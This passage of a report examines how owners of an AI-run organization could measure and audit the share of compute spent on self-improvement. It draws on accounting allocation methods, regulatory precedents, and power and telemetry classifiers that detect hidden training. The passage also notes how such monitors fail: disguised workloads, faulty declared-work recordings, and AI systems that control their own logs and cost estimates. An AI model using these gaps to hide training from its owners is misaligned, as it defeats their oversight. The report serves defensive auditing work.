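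This ratio is useful to an investor, but it doesn't measure the split between training and serving customers. If Anthropic moved $1 billion of compute from customers to training and revenue stayed the same, the ratio would not change. Anthropic also counts the cloud companies' cut as revenue, which raises the ratio. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) puts sales through those companies at more than 40% of the total. If the cloud companies keep a quarter of the price and Anthropic recorded only its own share, the ratio for the first half of 2026 would be 1.64 instead of 1.82.

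EconoTimes, Sacra and Parekh give only the total compute expense, and it is unclear whether the notes to the accounts divide it between training and inference. The closest figures to a split are in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, which reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers (the cost of revenue) and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development.

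The $9.7 billion can't be part of the $8.945 billion, because it is larger. It is probably the whole R&D expense, including salaries and stock-based pay. If so, R&D made up about 57% of Anthropic's operating costs, almost the same as OpenAI's 56% in 2025. The $2.4 billion looks more reliable because it is 15% of revenue, which matches the margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

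If the cost of revenue includes all the computing for paying customers, that computing cost at most $2.4 billion. At least $6.5 billion, or 73% of the compute expense, then went to other uses. Kahn also reports that the cost of revenue rose by 135% in a year, so it must have been about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. By the same calculation, at least 56% of the compute expense went to other uses in that period. Anthropic's split may therefore have moved towards R&D while OpenAI's moved away from it. But the other uses include serving free users, the staff's own use of Claude and idle chips as well as R&D, so their share doesn't measure spending on self-improvement.

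The filing can also be used to check Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2025, which totals $6.8 billion, with $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference. The training figure came from a press report. Epoch AI estimated the inference figure from revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) of 40%.

Sacra gives $4.381 billion of compute expense for the first nine months of 2025. Revenue in the last quarter was $2.04 billion, and Tully's ratio of revenue to compute cost, 0.69, implies that compute cost about $2.96 billion. The actual total for the year was therefore about $7.3 billion, and Epoch AI's estimate was only 7% too low.

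That is a good result for an outside estimate, but it confirms only the total. R&D took 56% of compute if the missing $0.5 billion was inference, and 63% if it was R&D. The total could also be close because two larger errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled.

Strauss and O'Reilly point out that the filing also omits how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) Anthropic handled for customers, what each token cost, and how much of the computing capacity it has ordered is in use. They want the regulator to require such figures in a standard form, much as oil companies must report their production and the average cost of a barrel.

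Figures on tokens would help a principal as well as an investor, because tokens times cost per token gives the spending on customers. Anthropic could probably also produce a split from its own records, since Forlini reports that it has built software to assign its workloads to different chips and suppliers. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement. If that is right, the cost of the plan would be worth publishing.

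### Accounting choices that move the ratio

Two developers that use their computers in the same way can report quite different splits between R&D and serving customers, partly because they can account for free users differently. OpenAI serves around a billion people, many of whom pay nothing, and a company can treat inference for free users as a cost of revenue or as marketing. Suppose a developer's compute spending is $4 billion for training and experiments, $3 billion for paying customers and $3 billion for free users. An outsider who subtracts the cost of revenue from total compute, as in the calculation for Anthropic above, will get 40% for R&D if free use is in the cost of revenue and 70% if it is in marketing. The hail insurer would face the same choice over a tool that gives free quotes to farmers who haven't joined.

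Leases also affect the ratio. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that, until recently, Anthropic mostly bought computing as a cloud service and recorded the expense as capacity became available. It is now leasing equipment directly and will spread the cost over time. Its five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom total $161 billion, or about $32 billion a year if spread evenly, which is far more than its total compute expense for the first nine months of 2026.

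Some leases count as a form of borrowing under US accounting rules, and the company then records the interest separately from its operating costs. This can distort the split between training and inference costs if the leased chips are used mainly for one of them. A developer might spend $6 billion a year on training and $4 billion on inference, so R&D is 60% of its compute spending. If it moves the training to leased chips and $1 billion of the cost becomes interest, its operating costs will include $5 billion for training out of $9 billion for compute, or 56%.

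Capital spending, the money a company pays for equipment and buildings, would not show the change either. According to Tully, Anthropic's was only $482 million in the first half of 2026 because the company rented nearly everything.

When a principal compares compute with total costs, the result depends on whether the total includes employees' pay in shares. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, but an "adjusted" operating profit of $1.62 billion after excluding $2.3 billion in non-cash charges, including pay in shares. Compute was 53% of operating costs with those charges and 61% without them.

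In the third quarter, the company recorded another $2 billion for matching its employees' charitable donations with shares. This reduced compute's share of operating costs from about 64% to 56%. Epoch AI included share-based pay when it compared Anthropic with MiniMax and Z.ai, so its percentages are not comparable with figures that exclude it.

Cloud credits are prepaid computing that a cloud company gives to a developer, sometimes in return for shares. If a developer uses $1 billion of credits for training, no cash changes hands, so a principal who tracks spending through the bank account won't see that training cost. The developer's accounts should include it, but the amount recorded depends on whether the accountants value the credits at the list price or at the discounted price a large customer would get.

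Other arrangements between developers and their suppliers are harder to classify. Cape Fear Advisors describes one between Anthropic and Amazon, which sells computing to Anthropic and owns part of it. Anthropic can borrow more as Amazon delivers more computing capacity, through notes that can convert into shares. Unlike credits, this arrangement appears in both the cash and expense figures, but Amazon is partly financing its own sales, so the price may not be what an independent customer would pay.

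The price of compute can also change without any change in its use. Anthropic's compute expense rose by 77% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and $5 billion of it was for short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. If short-term capacity cost twice as much, the company had only about a third more compute than before. If the expensive chips served customers, R&D's share of compute spending would have fallen solely because of their price.

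Long contracts can also raise the R&D share without anyone deciding to spend more on self-improvement. Anthropic usually orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Tully calculates that it can't cancel about 70% of its large infrastructure deals by value. Yet Kahn points out that Anthropic's customers can often leave with little or no notice. If sales fell short, Anthropic would have spare chips that it had already paid for, and research would be an obvious use for them. The same could happen at the insurer after a summer with little hail, so the farmers should compare the number of claims with the forecast before they treat a higher share as a sign of drift.

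## Splitting costs that improve both customer products and the organization's own models

AI companies' accounts put each dollar of compute under one heading, such as research or the cost of serving customers, but some spending belongs under both. If one training run produces a model that reads photographs for the farmers and also plans the hail insurer's future, the run is a joint cost, meaning one outlay that yields two or more results, so no part of it belongs to one result alone.

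Splitting shared costs was a problem long before AI. A cow yields both beef and a hide, and better records wouldn't show how much of its feed went into the hide, because there is no true division between the two. *Controlling Cross-Subsidy Between Regulated and Competitive Services* (1987), a report by GAO, the office that audits US federal programs for Congress, concluded that economics and accounting offer guidance on dividing such costs but no single right way to do it. An accountant can, however, estimate how much it would have cost to produce only the beef or only the hide.

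### Where joint costs arise in AI

The most obvious case is a base model that serves both customers and the organization. The insurer might fine-tune one copy for claims and use another to draft budgets and write software, and both would depend on the same earlier training.

Customer traffic can also become training data. When a farmer writes to dispute a payment, the reply is commissioned work, but the insurer may use the exchange to train its next model. Storing and labeling the letters costs little, but similar data might be expensive to buy. The AI might also ask farmers extra questions because the answers would be useful for training. The inference used to ask those questions is self-improvement, even though the insurer records it as customer service.

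The third case is a general upgrade bought for one client. Suppose a group of fruit growers hires the insurer to assess damaged apples and pays to train its model for the work. If the training also makes the model better at reasoning, the insurer keeps that improvement after the contract ends. The growers caused the spending but get only part of the benefit.

### One budget, several answers

Suppose that in a later year the insurer, with its budget scaled to 100, spends 50 on serving the farmers, 10 on purely internal research and 40 on a shared training run. The run keeps the claims model up to its agreed standard, which is upkeep, and makes the insurer better at planning, which is general capability. Only the planning part counts as self-improvement. Separate runs would have cost 30 for the farmers and 20 for internal planning, so sharing saves 10.

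If the insurer leaves out the shared run, on the grounds that it had to train a claims model anyway, its self-improvement share is 10%. If it counts the whole run, the share is 50%. If it counts only part of the run, which makes up 40% of spending, the share falls between those two figures.

**Physical use** divides the cost by a measured quantity, such as tokens or chip-hours. If internal planning generates 10% of the model's tokens, 4 of the 40 is assigned to it, and the share is 14%. This is simple if each job is labeled with its purpose. But the insurer pays for the run before anyone uses the model, so it has to forecast the use or wait until it can measure it.

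**Sales value** divides the cost in proportion to what each product would sell for. Meat companies can do this because beef and hides both have market prices. The insurer doesn't sell its internal planning, so it would have to estimate a price, perhaps from what other developers charge. If it set the price itself, it could get almost any result. If planning would sell for three times as much per token as claims work, it would make up 25% of the value and be assigned 10 of the 40, for a share of 20%.

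**Incremental cost** is the cost one purpose adds when the other is already paid for. The shared run costs 10 more than a run for the farmers alone, so internal planning adds 10 and the share is 20%. The farmers pay 30, as they would have without sharing, and the whole saving goes to internal planning.

**Stand-alone cost** is what one purpose would cost by itself. Charging internal planning its full stand-alone cost of 20 gives a share of 30%, and the farmers get the whole saving. A compromise divides the 40 in proportion to the two stand-alone costs, 30 for the farmers and 20 for internal planning. Internal planning then bears 16, and the share is 26%.

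**The Shapley value**, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, averages what each purpose adds over every order in which the purposes could join. If the farmers come first, internal planning adds 10. If internal planning comes first, it costs 20. The average is 15, so the share is 25%. For any number of uses, the formula is:

cost charged to use i = sum, over every group S that includes i, of [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! ÷ n!] × [c(S) − c(S without i)]

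Here n is the number of uses, s is the number in the group, and c(S) is the lowest cost of serving that group.

| Treatment of the shared run | Part charged to internal planning | Self-improvement share |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0 | 10% |
| Physical use (10% of tokens) | 4 | 14% |
| Sales value (planning at three times the price) | 10 | 20% |
| Incremental cost | 10 | 20% |
| Shapley value | 15 | 25% |
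| In proportion to stand-alone cost | 16 | 26% |
| Full stand-alone cost | 20 | 30% |
| Count all of it | 40 | 50% |

### Which answers are fair to the farmers

Some of these answers are easier to defend than others. GAO quotes a test that the US Department of Justice proposed for telephone companies. Under that test, an allocation is free of subsidy if every service and every group of services pays at least its incremental cost and no more than its stand-alone cost. The insurer's internal planning should therefore bear between 10 and 20 of the shared run's cost, which puts the share between 20% and 30%.

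The physical-use figure of 14% fails this test because it charges the farmers 36 for a run they could have had for 30, so they subsidize the planning model. Counting the whole run fails in the other direction because it charges internal planning 40 for something that costs 20 by itself. The whole-run figure can still be a useful upper limit on spending that might involve self-improvement, but it isn't a fair estimate of what self-improvement costs.

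In *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982) tried seven methods of dividing a shared cost on a real case. They combined 18 municipalities in southern Sweden into six groups that could share a water system for 83.82 million kronor, compared with 108.61 million if each group built its own. The group around Malmö would have paid 20.81 million alone, but dividing the shared cost by population charged it 34.22 million. A much smaller group, K, would have paid from 3.19 million to 7.30 million, depending on the method.

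The study also shows that the Shapley value is less reliable when there are more than two users. Three of the Swedish groups could have built a system together for 27.26 million, but their Shapley values added up to 27.69 million, so they would have paid less by leaving. In some cases, no allocation satisfies every group. The number of cost estimates also grows quickly. Three uses of a model require seven estimates, while 18 municipalities would have required 262,143, so the researchers combined them into six units.

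Young and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every situation, but they particularly criticize one that was standard for American dams and reservoirs. It charges each user its incremental cost, then divides the remaining cost in proportion to each user's remaining benefits. When the researchers added a cost overrun of 4 million kronor to the Swedish project, this method reduced K's bill by 160,000 kronor.

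Training runs can also cost more than planned. If the insurer's shared run cost 46 instead of 40, the farmers and internal planning would each pay 3 more under the Shapley value, while internal planning would pay all 6 under incremental cost. The farmers might prefer incremental cost if the insurer's AI systems had decided to make the run bigger, but it would be unreasonable if the claims model had caused the overrun.

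### Why the method should stay fixed

An organization that can change how it splits shared costs can choose which percentage to report. Suppose the insurer reports 25% using the Shapley value. The next year, it increases purely internal research from 10 to 14, cuts the cost of serving farmers from 50 to 46, and repeats the shared run at the same cost. The Shapley value would give 29%. If the insurer switches to incremental cost, it can report 24%, and the farmers will think that spending on self-improvement has fallen.

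It could also keep the method and change which costs the method covers. If the insurer moves its 10 of internal research into the shared run, the run costs 50 and no purely internal research remains. An accountant who leaves out shared runs would now report 0% instead of 10%. Allocating by physical use, still at 10% of tokens, would give 5% instead of 14%. The Shapley value would stay at 25%, and the range from incremental to stand-alone cost at 20% to 30%, because these depend on what each purpose would cost without the other, which doesn't change when a cost moves to a different heading.

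The weakness of these methods is that someone has to estimate the cost of runs that never happened. If the insurer claims that a run for the farmers alone would have cost 38 instead of 30, the incremental cost falls from 10 to 2, and the share based on it falls from 20% to 12%. The Shapley share falls less, from 25% to 21%, and the share based on proportional stand-alone costs falls only from 26% to 24%. The farmers shouldn't rely on the insurer's AI systems for this estimate. They could ask an outside developer for a quote on a model that only handles claims.

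Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, argues more generally that any such method can give managers a reason to change how they produce things. He argues that a method should at least reward efficiency, so that a product's unit charge falls when it becomes cheaper to make. The Aumann-Shapley price mechanism, which extends the Shapley value to goods produced in continuous quantities, is the only symmetric method that meets this condition. It charges each product its average marginal cost as all outputs grow in proportion from zero to their actual levels.

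The insurer should therefore report the whole range, 20% to 30%, along with one figure inside it and the size of the shared run. The Shapley value is a reasonable choice for the single figure, because with two uses it falls in the middle of the range. The farmers should choose the method before the training starts, and this matters more than the exact method they choose. If the method has to change, the insurer should recalculate earlier years under the new one.

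### What telephone regulators learned

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) faced a similar problem with telephone companies. These companies sold basic telephone service at regulated prices, often as monopolies, but also wanted to use the same networks for competitive services such as voice mail. If they assigned too much of the shared cost to basic service, telephone customers would pay for the new ventures, which is known as cross-subsidy.

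At first, the FCC largely avoided the problem by requiring separate subsidiaries with their own computers and staff. If the insurer did the same, it would spend 50 on two training runs instead of 40 on one. Its self-improvement share would be 30 out of 110, or 27%, and there would be no shared run to split. In 1986 the FCC decided that separation cost the public more than it was worth and switched to accounting rules.

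The FCC already knew how difficult it would be to divide costs. From 1965 to 1981, it had tried to divide AT&T's costs among the company's regulated services. AT&T wanted to use incremental cost, while the FCC's staff wanted a method that distributed all costs. The staff presented seven versions, and in 1976 the commission chose a modified version of one, but AT&T never produced a manual for it that satisfied the FCC. The interim manual that the FCC approved in 1981 divided costs among only four broad categories.

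In its 1986 rules, the FCC again rejected incremental cost. New services add little to the cost of an existing network, so that method could have left basic telephone customers paying all the shared costs. Under the rules, companies assigned costs directly wherever possible. They divided the rest according to what caused each cost, or by an indirect link to another cost. If they could find neither, they used a general ratio based on the costs already assigned.

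For the insurer, that general ratio would be 50 (the cost of serving farmers) to 10 (the cost of purely internal research). It would assign 6.7 of the shared run's cost to internal planning, making the share 16.7%. This is below the subsidy-free range, which supports a criticism GAO mentions, that distributing all costs doesn't necessarily prevent cross-subsidy. The ratio is also easy to manipulate, because moving all internal research into the shared run would reduce the share to zero. The FCC expected companies to need the general ratio for only 10% to 20% of their costs, but shared training could be a much larger part of an AI organization's budget.

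The FCC had a better rule for equipment. Companies divided its cost based on the highest relative use they forecast for the competitive services over the equipment's life. Under this rule, if the insurer expects internal planning to grow from 10% of the model's tokens to 40%, it would charge planning 16 of the 40 from the start, for a share of 26%. The rule prevents an organization from training a large model for its own future use while the farmers pay for nearly all of it, but it still depends on an honest forecast.

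Telephone companies reasonably objected to distributing all costs, because a service can be worth offering if its price covers the costs it adds, even if it can't also cover an assigned part of the shared costs. The economist Alfred Kahn (1996) went further and urged the FCC to abandon cost allocation in favor of incremental cost. In the insurer's case, suppose better planning is worth 12 to the farmers and adds only 10 to the cost of the shared run. It is worth adding, but a Shapley charge of 15 would make it look like a loss. The farmers should use incremental cost to decide whether to add planning to the run, and keep the fixed method for reporting what share of the budget went to self-improvement.

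Written rules also weren't enough without auditors. GAO's *FCC's Oversight Efforts to Control Cross-Subsidization* (1993) reports that on-site audits by FCC staff found more than $300 million in misallocated costs that outside accountants had missed. At one company, employees recorded their time incorrectly for three years, so the company mistakenly charged about $130 million to regulated services. Its outside accountant knew about the procedure and thought it complied with the rules. The FCC also reviewed 17 of the outside audits for 1990 and found at least one problem in 15 of them.

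The FCC had only 14 auditors, enough to cover every area about once every 18 years, but it couldn't penalize misallocations more than five years old. AI could make such audits much cheaper, but the farmers would need auditors that the insurer's own systems don't control.

Another method is to check whether a service's costs fall after some of its work is moved elsewhere. After the FCC deregulated the repair of telephone wiring inside homes, it expected the costs of regulated service to fall. Its computer system showed that they hadn't, and auditors who investigated found more than $200 million in misallocated costs. The farmers could make a similar check. If the insurer moves internal planning to a separate model, the cost of the claims model should fall. If it doesn't, the farmers may still be paying for planning.

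The FCC exempted the largest US telephone companies from these cost-assignment rules in 2008. Its *Wireline Competition Bureau Finds No Significant Adverse Comments on Direct Final Rule* (2026) confirmed the repeal of related reporting requirements, under which no company had filed for nearly two decades. Price caps limit what the exempted companies charge customers regardless of their costs, so moving costs between services no longer raises telephone bills in the same way. A fixed price per claim would similarly protect a client that only buys the insurer's services. It wouldn't fully protect the farmers who own the insurer, because they would still lose any money it wasted on itself.

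### What happened when contractors chose the base

Companies that sell to both the US government and private customers can gain by moving shared costs to government contracts that reimburse them. The US Cost Accounting Standards limit this on the contracts they cover. The standard on direct and indirect costs, reproduced in GovCWiki's *CAS 418*, requires contractors to have a written policy, group similar costs, and divide each group in reasonable proportion to who benefits from the costs or causes them.

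*Part 9904*, the text of the standards, also requires consistency. A contractor that divides planning costs in proportion to hours of labor may switch to the number of planning documents if a new contract needs unusually large amounts of planning. But it has to use the new measure for all its contracts, not only those where switching would be profitable, and amend the statement it gives the government describing its accounting.

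Some of the examples in the standards apply easily to AI. In one, a contractor's machining department sometimes works for other parts of the company, but the contractor leaves that labor out when it divides the department's overhead. The standards prohibit this because the outside contracts would then bear overhead that internal work helped to cause. Similarly, if 20% of the insurer's chip-hours go to internal research and its data center has overhead of 10, internal research should bear 2. Leaving those hours out would charge the whole 10 to the farmers.

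In another example, the manager of one contract is taking a company plane, and the manager of a second contract decides to come along. The standards allow the company to divide the cost of the flight between the two contracts. If the company charged the second contract only the incremental cost, that contract would pay almost nothing. Internal planning is like the second contract when an organization adds it to a training run already scheduled for customers.

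Contractors and auditors have still disagreed about which base is fair. The Government Contractor (2006) describes a dispute over AM General, which makes the Humvee. In 1995, the company told the government that it would stop allocating manufacturing overhead by labor and instead charge the same amount to every vehicle, military or commercial. Defense auditors objected in a draft report and estimated the effect at about $1,650 per vehicle. An AI organization could similarly split overhead equally among its models instead of by chip-hours. If it had nine small claims models and one planning model, the planning model would be charged a tenth of the overhead even if it used half the chips.

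But a new base can also correct an unfair one. The helicopter maker Sikorsky had overhead costs for handling and storing parts. According to the Federal Circuit's *Sikorsky Aircraft Corporation v. US* (2014), the government supplied some of the parts for its own helicopters, including engines. Sikorsky had to store these parts but didn't buy them, so splitting the overhead in proportion to purchases would have charged the government too little and commercial customers too much. Similarly, the insurer shouldn't split the cost of storing data in proportion to what it paid for the data, because the farmers send their photographs for free.

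Sikorsky changed its cost allocation method in 1998. The government claimed that the company's allocations from 1999 to 2005 broke the rules and, according to Inside Government Contracts (2015), demanded $80 million. It failed to prove this in court. It then demanded payment by arguing the opposite, that the same practices had complied with the rules, and lost again. The case shows how hard it is to challenge an allocation years later, even for a government with its own auditors. The farmers would be in a stronger position if the insurer had to justify any new allocation base before using it.

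In a case similar to the fruit growers' upgrade, ATK Thiokol improved one of its rocket motors in connection with a Mitsubishi contract and wanted to treat the development as its own research, an indirect cost it could spread across its contracts. According to the Federal Circuit, the trial court allowed this because the two companies hadn't intended the contract to pay for the development, there appeared to be a commercial market for the improved motor, and the treatment followed ATK's disclosed accounting practices.

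If the insurer followed this reasoning, its contract with the fruit growers would largely decide whether the upgrade counted as commissioned work or self-improvement. That gives the insurer too much freedom, since it helps write the contract. The farmers could instead treat the upgrade as another joint cost. If training the model only to assess apples would have cost 3 and the general upgrade cost 5, at least 2 should count as self-improvement, even if the fruit growers paid for all of it.

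## Measuring compute use from workload logs and outside records

Dividing a training run by tokens or chip-hours only works if someone knows what the chips were doing. Chan and colleagues propose a way of recording it. Their paper sets out 14 metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research and development, and for how this affects AI progress and human oversight. One metric is the breakdown of compute by activity mentioned earlier, measured in arithmetic operations. It divides training into pretraining, mid-training and post-training, and separates internal inference from external deployment. (Mid-training is an intermediate stage in which developers continue pretraining on a smaller amount of better or more specialized data.)

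The paper focuses most on internal inference. If AI agents are taking over research, internal inference should grow relative to external inference, while ordinary business growth should increase both. The farmers who own the hail insurer could make a similar comparison. If its agents used twice as much inference in a year when the number of claims stayed the same, the farmers should ask what the extra inference was used for.

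Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as moderate to high. AI companies probably track compute closely already, because they have to control costs and reserve hardware months before a pretraining run. Sorting that compute into categories is harder. Chan and colleagues suggest using one classifier to tag the jobs that users submit to a computing cluster and another to tag the logs of internal agents and chats. The insurer would need both, because the first classifier would give the same tag to an agent that writes claims software and an agent that writes training code for the planning model.

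They also rate the information as highly sensitive because it would show rivals how much compute a company has and how productively the company uses it. They therefore suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. This reason for secrecy is weaker at the insurer, because its owners are not its rivals.

The metric has other limits. Companies may define the categories differently, and the balance between internal and external inference depends partly on markets and investors. More efficient methods can also reduce the compute an activity needs. If the insurer found a way to train its models with half the compute, its training share would fall even though its AI was improving just as fast.

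### Recognizing training from the outside

The easiest way to classify a job is to read its label. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) sorted the jobs in two clusters by the division that ran them and by details such as job names. Its results show that job counts are a poor measure of compute use. In one cluster, pretraining was 3.2% of jobs but took 94.0% of the chip time, while evaluation made up most of the jobs but took 0.8%.

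One month's log could also give a misleading picture of the year, because the mix of jobs can change as a project progresses. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-chip Japanese cluster while a single language-model project had exclusive use of it. Chip time shifted from large jobs to medium-sized ones as the project moved from initial training to refinement.

Even if nobody can trust the labels, training leaves physical traces. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into three phases. The forward pass computes an output, the backward pass computes how each weight contributed to the error, and the optimizer update changes the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

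*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help to regulate AI, lists signs that a provider can observe without reading its customers' code or data. A provider could check them in this order:

1. Number of chips: large training runs need many chips with fast connections between them. In the 2024 cluster study, pretraining jobs often used more than 100 chips, while evaluation jobs typically used fewer than four.
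2. Duration: the number of chips multiplied by the hours of use limits how much training could have taken place.
3. Chip activity: training tends to keep chips constantly busy, while inference varies with demand.
4. Network traffic: during a large training run, servers exchange a lot of data with one another in regular patterns but little with the internet. A customer service receives requests and sends answers.
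5. Power: chips in a large run alternate between computing and exchanging results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls rhythmically.

It is better to combine several signs when inferring what a job was doing. If 64 of the insurer's chips ran steadily for six hours at night and communicated only with one another, they were probably training a model. A job that became busy after a hailstorm was probably processing claims. Steady use alone doesn't establish that the chips were training a model, because reprocessing all of last year's photographs overnight would keep them just as steadily busy.

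Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested an automatic classifier that uses nine of a chip's built-in measurements, including power, temperature and memory use, read once a second. They ran 162 workloads on nine types of chip, and the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. On the hardest workloads, including some that they had deliberately disguised, accuracy was only 43% to 87%.

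Even with the higher figure, the farmers would still have to check the flagged jobs. The classifier caught 98.9% of training runs but also flagged about 3% of other runs. If 50 of the insurer's 1,000 jobs were training, the classifier would correctly flag about 49 of them and wrongly flag about 29 others, so more than a third of the flagged jobs would not be training.

Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. An auditor could use its own probe rather than rely on built-in measurements read by the organization's software. The result still needs testing on other chips.

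Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but trained the classifier only on permitted work, so that it flags anything else. The classifier flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

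This approach suits the farmers, who know what work they commissioned, but it might be hard to scale up. If the insurer rents chips at $2 an hour, its $6 million compute budget buys 3 million chip-hours a year, or about 340 chips running continuously. At Kimpson's rate, those chips would raise more than 900 false alarms a day.

The check also needs a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which an auditor would notice immediately. With another faulty recording, it raised no alarms and so missed all 188 episodes. Auditors can often discover such a fault by running some training themselves. The working monitor flagged all of this training, while the faulty one flagged only 0.17%. Since this test doesn't catch every fault, auditors should also supervise the recording.

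### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Much of the computing in reinforcement learning is inference, because the model has to generate the attempts, known as rollouts, that it learns from.

In an experiment with a model of 32 billion weights, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found that rollouts took 49% of the time in an average step, and 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. *ROSE* (2026) measured more than 70%, and *BatchGen* (2026) gives 60% to 80%.

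If $1 million of the insurer's $1.5 million in training compute went to reinforcement learning, and costs were proportional to time, between $490,000 and $800,000 of that $1 million would look like inference. The self-improvement share of compute would then appear to be 12% to 17% instead of 25%.

Labeling each chip as a training chip or an inference chip wouldn't solve the problem, because the same chip can do both. ROSE generates rollouts on chips that also serve customers, and *CTRL* (2026) describes a system in which the same chip generates rollouts and updates weights at the same time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation.

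The farmers should instead classify computing by where its output went, since supporting work should be counted with the work it supports. The computing that generated and scored a rollout belongs with the training run that used the rollout. The insurer's log would have to record where every job's output went, because nobody could reconstruct that from power use or network traffic.

### Dollars, chip-hours and operations

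Chan and colleagues define their metric in operations, while company accounts are in dollars. The two measures give different shares because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

Reinforcement learning is less efficient as well. Denain and Wu, who assume 15% to 35% utilization for ordinary training, give 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, which shows how uncertain these figures are. If all chips cost the same per hour, the conversion is:

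an activity's share of operations = (its spending × its utilization) ÷ (the sum of spending × utilization over all activities)

If the insurer spent $1 million on reinforcement learning at 10% utilization and $500,000 on fine-tuning at 25%, reinforcement learning would account for 67% of the spending and 44% of the operations. If reinforcement learning ran at 5% utilization instead, its share of the operations would be 29%.

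An organization that ran many wasteful experiments would therefore look more restrained if it reported operations instead of chip-hours. Chip-hours are a better main measure for the farmers because they include the time chips spend waiting and suppliers already count them for billing. Operations are more useful for estimating how much training a model received.

### Records the organization doesn't control

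Chan and colleagues acknowledge that companies would collect most of these metrics themselves, so outsiders might struggle to verify them. The problem is worse in an AI-run organization, where the AI systems that request the chips might also name the jobs, write the logs and maintain the classifier.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an inspector two tasks, which are to check that the declared uses of compute are accurate and that there are no undeclared ones. The paper is about agreements between countries, but the farmers have the same two tasks and would need several records to complete them.

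| Record | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoices | How many chips the organization rented and for how long | What the chips computed |
| Chip inventory | The most that the organization's own chips could compute | Whether the chips were busy, and with what |
| Electricity meter | Total energy use, and sometimes the rhythm of a large training run | The purpose of the work, or its exact amount |
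| Auditor's sensor on a chip | Whether the chip is training or doing the declared work | Whom the training benefits |
| Auditor's sample of jobs | Whether declared work took place and how much compute it needed | Work that nobody declared |

Cloud invoices are probably the best place to start. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers already record which hardware each customer uses and for how long for billing, and customers would find these records very difficult or impossible to alter. Multiplying chip-hours by the chip's peak speed gives an upper limit on the computation. The insurer used 3 million chip-hours on chips that can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, so the limit is about 11 trillion trillion operations, and the real figure would be far lower.

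The invoices have to come directly from every supplier, and the farmers should compare them with the insurer's bank payments. This check would be much less useful if the insurer owned its data center, because it would be both customer and provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests direct inspections or whistleblower schemes for such cases. An inventory of the insurer's own chips would help, but Rahman and Tajdari point out that a register of chips is not enough unless the regulator also knows what the chips are being used for.

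Electricity meter readings are harder to interpret. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site with the equivalent of 100 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 100 kilowatts, and finds nothing in that power use that would let an outside observer distinguish the site from others. Even at 10,000 chips and 10 megawatts, the size of the load doesn't identify the site as an AI data center. At that rate, the insurer's 340 chips would draw roughly 340 kilowatts.

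More frequent power readings could reveal the regular schedule of a large training run. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. When the operator wasn't hiding anything, their method detected at least 96% of training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. They haven't yet tested it on a real data center, and some bulk inference also has the kind of regular schedule it detects.

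Meters are even less informative about the amount of computation. The basic relationship is simple:

metered energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and an outside meter doesn't measure any of these. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured their effects on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, meter readings alone couldn't rule out undeclared computation equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity over the whole period. The figure can exceed 1 because chips work faster in some number formats than in the declared one. Under the tightest conditions they considered, which included rerunning the declared work, the uncertainty fell to 5.9% of capacity. For the insurer, that would still be about 177,000 chip-hours, worth $354,000,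 or half the cost of the planning model in the earlier example.

*SciCheck* (2026) shows how an auditor could rerun part of a training run. The organization divides the run into short segments and saves the weights at the start and end of each. It then publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of these records, so it can't change them later without the auditor noticing. After that, a random draw chooses the segments to check. The auditor restores the starting weights, repeats the same steps with the same data and compares the result with the saved end weights. If 5% of the segments were false, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

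Sampling can also test what the insurer reports about inference. For example, invoices might show 3 million chip-hours, of which the insurer logged 750,000 as training and 2.25 million as handling 10,000 claims. An auditor reruns 200 randomly chosen claims and finds that they need an average of 180 chip-hours each, not 225. At that rate, handling all the claims would take only 1.8 million chip-hours, so the insurer has to account for another 450,000, worth $900,000. It may have kept chips idle in case of a hailstorm, or it may have used them for rollouts. The farmers now know how much compute is unaccounted for, although they can't determine from the audit how it was used.

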